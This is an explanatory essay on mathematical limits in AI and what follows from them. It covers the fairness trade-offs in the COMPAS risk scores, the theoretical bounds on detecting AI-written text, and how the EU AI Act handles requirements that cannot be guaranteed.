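To test whether the error rate has a floor, researchers would have to hold usefulness constant. They could require models to answer at least 90% of the questions whose answers are available, allow search and other tools, penalize errors heavily, and use new questions each time. If the share of wrong answers stopped falling at, say, 2% across several developers and several generations of models, that would be good evidence of a floor. A 2% floor would matter far more for drug doses than for pub quizzes.

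A theorem could help too, if it covered models after post-training and gave a number. Kalai and Vempala's comes closest so far, because researchers can estimate the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. It would need an extension showing how many correct answers a developer must give up to get the error rate below that share.

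## The theorem that fairness criteria conflict

The theorems about hallucination don't establish how often any real model will make things up. Two theorems from 2016 match the systems they describe much more closely. They concern risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another crime. A score can treat two groups equally in several ways that all sound fair, but the theorems show that, except in two special cases, no score can do so in all of these ways at once.

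### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Many US courts use it. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called it "biased against blacks" in *Machine Bias*.

They explained their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They took scores from 2013 and 2014, treated 5 or more as "higher risk", and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The results for Black and white defendants were:

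| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

People on both sides of the dispute drew on these counts, but they calculated different things from them:

- The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends. It was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.
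- The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants.
- The false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk label. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants.
- The predictive value is the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffend. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

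ProPublica argued that a Black defendant who would not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a similar white defendant to get a higher-risk label from COMPAS. Northpointe replied that the label meant about the same risk in both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also defended COMPAS. Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the United States Courts.

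Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had mistakenly kept people with less than two years of records if they had reoffended but left them out if they had not. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and distorted the predictive values, but it barely changed the false-positive rates. ProPublica's main finding and Northpointe's reply therefore both still hold. In The Washington Post, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016) described the central disagreement as "a subtle ethical question" about what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

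### Chouldechova's identity

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. Her 2017 paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the four quantities. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, V is the predictive value, and m is the false-negative rate.

1. In this group, pN people reoffend. The score misses a share m of them, so it correctly flags pN(1 − m).
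2. Those people are a share V of everyone flagged. The number of people flagged wrongly is therefore (1 − V)/V times as large.
3. The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend. Dividing the number flagged wrongly by this gives

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − m).

Suppose a score has a predictive value of 70% and misses 30% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%. The score flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. They are 70% of everyone flagged, so the score also flags 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 30%. In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The score flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 90 of the 700 others, a false-positive rate of about 13%.

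If the base rates differ, an imperfect score can therefore equalise at most two of the other three quantities. With Broward County's base rates, equal predictive values and equal false-negative rates would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

Chouldechova calculated that matching the false-positive rates while keeping predictive values equal would require the score to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

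### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group, so 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend.
- Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
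- Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. The reasoning is short. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of non-reoffenders, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so

p = py + (1 − p)x, and therefore p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

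If x is zero, y must be 1. Every non-reoffender then has a score of 0 and every reoffender a score of 1, so prediction is perfect. If x is not zero, p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal.

This theorem needs much weaker linking premises than most of the impossibility arguments about AI. It covers every way of assigning scores and does not depend on unlimited memory, an unproved conjecture or an input built to defeat the system. Its conditions held for COMPAS, because the predictions were far from perfect and the base rates in the data differed between groups.

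The premise that a new arrest is a good measure of reoffending does need checking. Chouldechova points out that the police had solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to the latest FBI figures at the time. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates may be misleading, and so may any test of fairness that uses them. The conflict would remain whatever outcome people measured, unless the groups had equal base rates for it.

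The arithmetic applies equally to human judges. A judge who releases some defendants and detains others produces the same four counts, and Kleinberg and colleagues say their conclusion holds for human decision-makers. Returning to judges' intuition would therefore not avoid the conflict and would probably hide it, because judges rarely write down a probability that anyone could check. Chouldechova adds that risk tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and warns against abandoning them because of "negative headlines".

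### Two ways of misreading the theorems

The theorems show only that certain equalities conflict when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. A court that cares about just one of these equalities can still satisfy it. Researchers often call these results "the impossibility of fairness", which makes them sound much broader than they are. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, quotes an article that concluded that "total fairness cannot be achieved". Buchman (2025), in an expert paper for a UN Women meeting, also writes of "the mathematical impossibility of simultaneous fairness", but then names the three criteria and the base-rate condition.

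The other misreading is that algorithms are to blame. In late 2016 the reporters covered the new research under the headline *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say*, and wrote that the bias "arises inevitably from the test's design". In January 2017 the Wisconsin State Public Defender, under the same title, presented the theorems as "new research to support a racial bias challenge to COMPAS". They are weak support for a challenge to COMPAS in particular, because any imperfect tool with equal predictive values would have unequal error rates, and so would any judge whose decisions had the same property.

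ProPublica's article also contains evidence against its headline. Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The bias ProPublica had reported could therefore be avoided, but only by giving up equal predictive values. Predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants.

By ProPublica's counts, giving Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants would mean wrongly flagging about 380 fewer Black defendants but missing about 380 more who went on to reoffend. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether it is worse to jail someone unnecessarily or to release someone who commits a crime.

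### Settling for approximate equality

Few people need two rates to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues relaxed the standard of success by allowing differences of up to 5 percentage points in false-positive rate, false-negative rate and predictive value. They found many workable combinations for groups whose base rates were less than 20 points apart. They say that base-rate gaps of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

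The result is easier to obtain if overall accuracy takes the place of predictive value. Let γ be the tolerance and d the gap between base rates. Bell and colleagues show that the share of all combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates that are workable is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

For a tolerance of 5 points and a gap of 20, this is 75%.

But existing tools may not achieve a workable combination. In the example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the false-positive rates were 17 points apart. Letting the predictive values differ by 5 points (72.5% and 67.5%) and the false-negative rates by 5 points (32.5% and 27.5%) still leaves a gap of about 11 points. A more accurate tool, with a predictive value of 90% in both groups and 30% of reoffenders still missed, would have false-positive rates of 7.8% and 3.3%, which is within the tolerance. This agrees with a further theorem by Kleinberg and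 colleagues, that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

Even then, people in the first group who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second, although the difference is only 4.5 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites research showing that differences and ratios can give different answers about which groups are worst off.

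Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for fair selections of people, with the predictive value limited to 70%, and usually found some. For loan defaults in Taiwan, for example, a selection of any size could be fair to both men and women. They found none for one Ukrainian exam outcome that applied to 4.3% of female students and 10.7% of male students, although the gap was only 6.4 points. Because the search used the true outcomes to choose people, it shows that fair selections can exist, but not that a model could find them without knowing the outcomes in advance.

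*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) likewise finds that approximate fairness is possible, but that it requires larger trade-offs as the gap between base rates grows. Approximation therefore works well when a tool is accurate and the groups have similar base rates. It is harder for COMPAS, where the predictive value is about 60% and the groups' base rates differ by 12 points.

### Choosing which criterion matters

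Another reply is that some criteria matter more than others, so giving one up may do little harm. Kleinberg and colleagues give a good reason to want calibration. If the same score meant a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group.

The computer scientist Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that error rates matter more. If they are unequal, he said, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Chouldechova's analysis quantifies this burden. If a high-risk label lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount, the average sentences of non-reoffenders in the two groups differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If the label added one year, then at COMPAS's false-positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, Black defendants who would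 not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

Chouldechova therefore suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be best to let predictive values differ, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. But Green notes that in the United States, an explicitly higher threshold for Black defendants would often violate the law against treating people differently because of their race.

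The best criterion depends on what the score is used for. If a high-risk label leads to jail, its mistakes harm people who are wrongly labelled (false positives), but if it leads to a place on a treatment programme, as with some other risk tools, the people who lose out are those it misses (false negatives). It is therefore hard to defend one criterion for every use, but a court or agency making a particular decision can often give good reasons for choosing one.

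### Changing the decision instead of the score

Green thinks choosing a criterion is too narrow a response. A perfectly accurate score would meet all the conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. But if judges detained everyone it predicted would reoffend, they would jail 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, by ProPublica's counts. Green attributes the difference in base rates to past and present discrimination, and argues that using such a score would punish Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

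Green proposes two kinds of reform, one to reduce the social inequalities that make base rates differ and the other to reduce the harm that follows from a bad score. If defendants with high scores were given help getting to court instead of being jailed, a false positive would do them very little harm.

Only the first reform could remove the mathematical conflict, by making base rates equal, and it would probably take decades. The second would make the conflict matter less. Neither would help a judge decide what to do about a dangerous defendant now, so courts would still need a criterion for the cases where they continue to detain people. But Green's argument usefully corrects the assumption that improving the score is a government's only option.

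The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead considers people who change their behaviour in response to the algorithm. Base rates then depend partly on the decision rule, so a government may be able to influence them through its choice of rule.

### Courts, agencies and guidance

The best-known court ruling on COMPAS came before the theorems. In *State v. Loomis*, in July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It required a written warning with each score, stating among other things that some studies "have raised questions" about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk. The court cited ProPublica's analysis and noted that Northpointe disputed it, but said it was in no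 position to judge the research, and did not choose between false-positive rates and predictive values as a measure of fairness.

The court came close to choosing between the fairness criteria, however, when it considered sex. Eric Loomis, the defendant, objected that COMPAS took gender into account. The court answered that a tool that ignored the difference between men and women would misclassify both, and that using gender "promotes accuracy". This is in effect an argument for calibration. The problem the court described appears in ProPublica's data from Broward County, which did not use Northpointe's separate test for women. Women with a high-risk score reoffended 47.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% for men.

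The theorems had little immediate effect on practice. Broward County officials told ProPublica in late 2016 that they had not changed how they used the scores. A judge who read the theorems then could rightly have concluded that rejecting COMPAS would not remove the need to choose between criteria.

US employment regulators had adopted a criterion long before, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule. Under this rule, selecting people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group is evidence of adverse impact. The rule compares selection rates and ignores errors, so even a perfectly accurate test can violate it. If 50% of one group's applicants and 30% of another's would do a job well, a test that identified exactly those people would select the second group at 60% of the rate for the first.

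Some newer rules name a fairness criterion and others don't. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), New York City requires employers to measure selection rates, while the EU's AI Act and Colorado's law require fairness or reasonable care without specifying a measure. Leaving the measure open lets a regulator adapt to different uses, but it also lets a company pick whichever criterion its product already meets, as Northpointe could with predictive value.

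The theorems have more clearly influenced the advice researchers give. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* lists decision diagrams and rules of thumb for choosing a criterion. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* recommends that sellers of hiring software disclose which definition of fairness they optimise for and which others it conflicts with. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that reporting only one measure can hide the trade-off, and it gives differences in both selection rates and error rates for each system it tests.

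It also describes a case in which researchers altered hiring data to equalise the base rates. By the usual measures, the groups then appeared to have reached parity, but a comparison with data from audit studies, in which researchers test how employers treat applicants from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%. Editing the data does not meet the theorems' exception for equal base rates, because the rates must be equal among the people the system will judge.

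## How laws and regulators have handled proven limits

A court still has to decide what to do with a defendant after learning that fairness criteria conflict. Legislators are in a similar position when they learn that nobody can guarantee what they want from an AI system. For example, theorists worked out in 2023 how well anyone could detect AI-written text, and the European Union (EU) now has a law about marking it.

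### The best any detector can do

A detector scores each text and flags it as AI-written if the score is above some threshold. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on every possible detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance T between AI text and human text. T is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that AI writes a text in the set and the probability that a person does. It is 0 if AI and people write exactly alike, and 1 if no text could come from both.

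The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + T.

Suppose T is 0.2 and a university will accept false alarms on 1% of honest essays. Then even the best possible detector can catch at most 21% of the AI-written ones. To catch 90%, T would have to be at least 0.89. Averaging over all thresholds gives a limit on a common measure of detectors, the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. That probability is at most 1/2 + T − T²/2, which is 0.68 when T is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

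The theorem covers detectors that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't give the value of T. The argument also depends on the assumption that T shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this intuitive but hard to analyse, and their evidence for it is thin. They compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Estimating T over whole texts was impractical, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimates fell as the models got larger, but this grouping hides most of the differences between texts, so the true value of T could be much larger and might not follow the same trend. Post-training may also give today's assistants habits that make their text easier to recognise.

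Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to work with, such as hundreds of posts from a suspected social media bot. They proved that the distance between sets of n AI texts and sets of n human texts approaches 1 as n grows, unless AI and human text are exactly alike.

For example, suppose AI and human posts differ only in that a certain kind of phrase appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human ones. T is then 0.1, and a guess based on one post is right 55% of the time. Counting the posts that contain the phrase among 101 independent posts from the same account gives the right answer about 84% of the time, and 301 posts raise this to 96%. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the number of texts needed grows as 1/T², so halving T requires about four times as many. They also tested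 a simple classifier on news and encyclopedia passages, and its summary score rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two.

The two theorems are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit applies to bundles of texts as well as single texts, and bundling increases the distance between human and AI text. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), calls the impossibility conclusion "pessimistic" because it leaves out the number and length of the texts. That criticism is fair when there is plenty of text, but a teacher may have only one essay, and its sentences are not independent of each other. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent sentences, but it requires more text. They also assume that all the samples come from the same source, whereas a student may write half an essay and have a chatbot write the rest.

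Developers can increase the distance by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, but watermarks can also fail when someone tries to defeat them.

### The EU's duty to mark AI output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. This avoids much of the difficulty of working out where an arbitrary text came from, because each provider only has to make its own output recognisable. The requirement does not help with text from developers who ignore it, so a missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

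According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, marks on AI-generated content must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". With this wording, the duty stays in force whatever impossibility theorems prove, and it can become stricter as the technology improves. The wording also gives companies an excuse, so someone has to decide what is feasible.

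The EU has mostly left that to a voluntary code of practice. Six independent experts led the drafting, which had more than 187 participants, and the final version came out on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate in early July. Companies that do not sign have to justify their own methods to the authorities.

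Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission has not identified any single marking technique that meets the Act's standards. The code therefore usually requires at least two, such as a watermark and signed metadata (information stored with a file). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), plain text needs only one technique because it cannot carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs no watermark.

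Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, defended the 200-token threshold by saying that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem suggests another reason for a threshold, since short texts contain little evidence.

The code also requires evidence of low error rates rather than certainty. According to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's summary, providers must show these rates on varied samples, including content from other companies' systems. Until there are recognised benchmarks, providers may use their own, so they can easily choose flattering ones. The code restricts the less reliable methods, including watermark detection in plain text, to specialists. This should prevent some false accusations, though teachers may not count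 as specialists.

The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July 2026, but according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (European Commission, 2026), they apply only after formal adoption, once every language version is ready. There is little evidence yet about how well any of this works, because the last grace period has only just ended.

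### Data "free of errors"

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be "free of errors and complete". Nobody could have met this requirement. If a dataset has a million labels and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. Some labels, such as whether a comment is offensive, have no agreed right answer.

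Technology companies and trade associations objected that the standard was unrealistic. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, inserted the words "to the best extent possible". It said it had made the requirements more technically feasible and less burdensome, citing data quality as an example. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 instead required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors". The final Act uses the Council's phrase and adds, as Parliament wanted, that the system's intended purpose matters.

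The change was therefore made partly because of cost and partly because it is impossible in practice to keep large datasets free of mistakes, which was clear without a theorem.

The new wording is achievable but vague, and companies will find it hard to know how many errors it allows until more technical standards exist. The EU expected such standards to make the requirements precise, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on how companies manage quality. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delay as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The rules for high-risk systems, including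 the data rule, now take effect in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Forbid, drop or measure

When a guarantee is unavailable, a government can forbid the activity, drop the requirement or accept a weaker assurance that people can check. Guarantees are still worth requiring where they are possible, as with the software properties that formal verification can prove.

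Yampolskiy is probably the best advocate of banning systems that nobody can guarantee are safe, at least for superintelligence. He argues that developers should not build a system if control can never be complete and one failure could kill everyone. The argument depends much more on the size and permanence of the harm than on the theorem. A ban that wasn't limited to such harms would have no obvious stopping point. Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary software, and a law against every program without a safety guarantee would forbid most programs in use.

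The EU did not go that far even for a very serious harm. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent. It also bans other AI systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A provider can meet this standard by using state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

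Vanderbilt University gave a good reason for switching off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. Turnitin claimed a false-positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so at that rate the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes a broader case against the AI Act, which she thinks places excessive demands on high-risk systems. She considers the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real".

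The main risk of dropping a requirement is that the harm continues and nobody is responsible for reducing it. Companies also have an interest in describing an expensive duty as impossible. A dropped requirement may be slow to return when the technology improves, as funding for neural networks was after the 1960s.

The remaining option is to replace the guarantee with measured error rates, safety margins and liability. Aviation regulators, for example, require that catastrophic failures of an aircraft system be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. For AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that developers should pay for harm their systems cause even if they were not careless. Because no company could pay for a global catastrophe, he also proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of one.

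Measuring error rates instead of requiring a guarantee works only if people measure the right thing. A detector that raises no false alarms on 299 randomly chosen human essays has, with 95% confidence, a false-positive rate below 1% for essays of that kind. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million essays, and the result could still be wrong for other kinds of essays. Aircraft engineers reach one in a billion by combining the failure rates of parts they understand, which nobody can yet do for a neural network's weights. Measurement is therefore a good substitute for a guarantee when errors are frequent and recoverable, but a poor one for a disaster that must never happen, where the case for a ban is stronger.

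### Questions for an official

Six questions would help an education official who has heard that AI-written essays have been mathematically proven undetectable and who has to decide whether schools may use detectors.

1. What exactly is impossible? No detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than T. This rules out reliable detection only when T is small.

2. What evidence connects the theorem to the systems in use? The official needs evidence about T for essays by current models. A detector that flags 60% of AI essays and 2% of human ones shows that T is at least 0.58 for essays like those. A bad detector does not show that T is small, because a better one might exist. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 for low accuracy. It had flagged 26% of AI texts and 9% of human ones in OpenAI's tests, which showed only that T was at least 0.17.

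3. Does the alternative escape the limit? A teacher who judges an essay by its text alone is also a detector, so the same limit applies. Teachers can do better only by using other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student.

4. Which relaxation would be enough, and what would it cost? A term's worth of essays gives a detector more to work with, but the accusation comes months late and may fail if the student used AI only once. Watermarks help only with text from developers who use them, and only if schools can get access to the detectors.

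5. What does each kind of mistake cost, and who pays? Take 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. With T = 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the best possible detector catches 210 of the AI essays and flags 90 honest ones, so 30% of the accused students are innocent. If AI wrote only 200 of the essays, about 70% are innocent. That might be tolerable if a flag leads to a conversation, but not if it leads to expulsion. The mistakes may also fall unevenly, since Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that several detectors often flagged essays by non-native English speakers.

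6. What result would change the decision? The official could allow detectors as grounds for a conversation if an independent test on local students' essays, including those by non-native speakers, found a false-positive rate below 1% and a useful rate of detection. The test would need repeating with each new generation of models. The EU plans to review its code at least every two years, which is probably too slow for this purpose.
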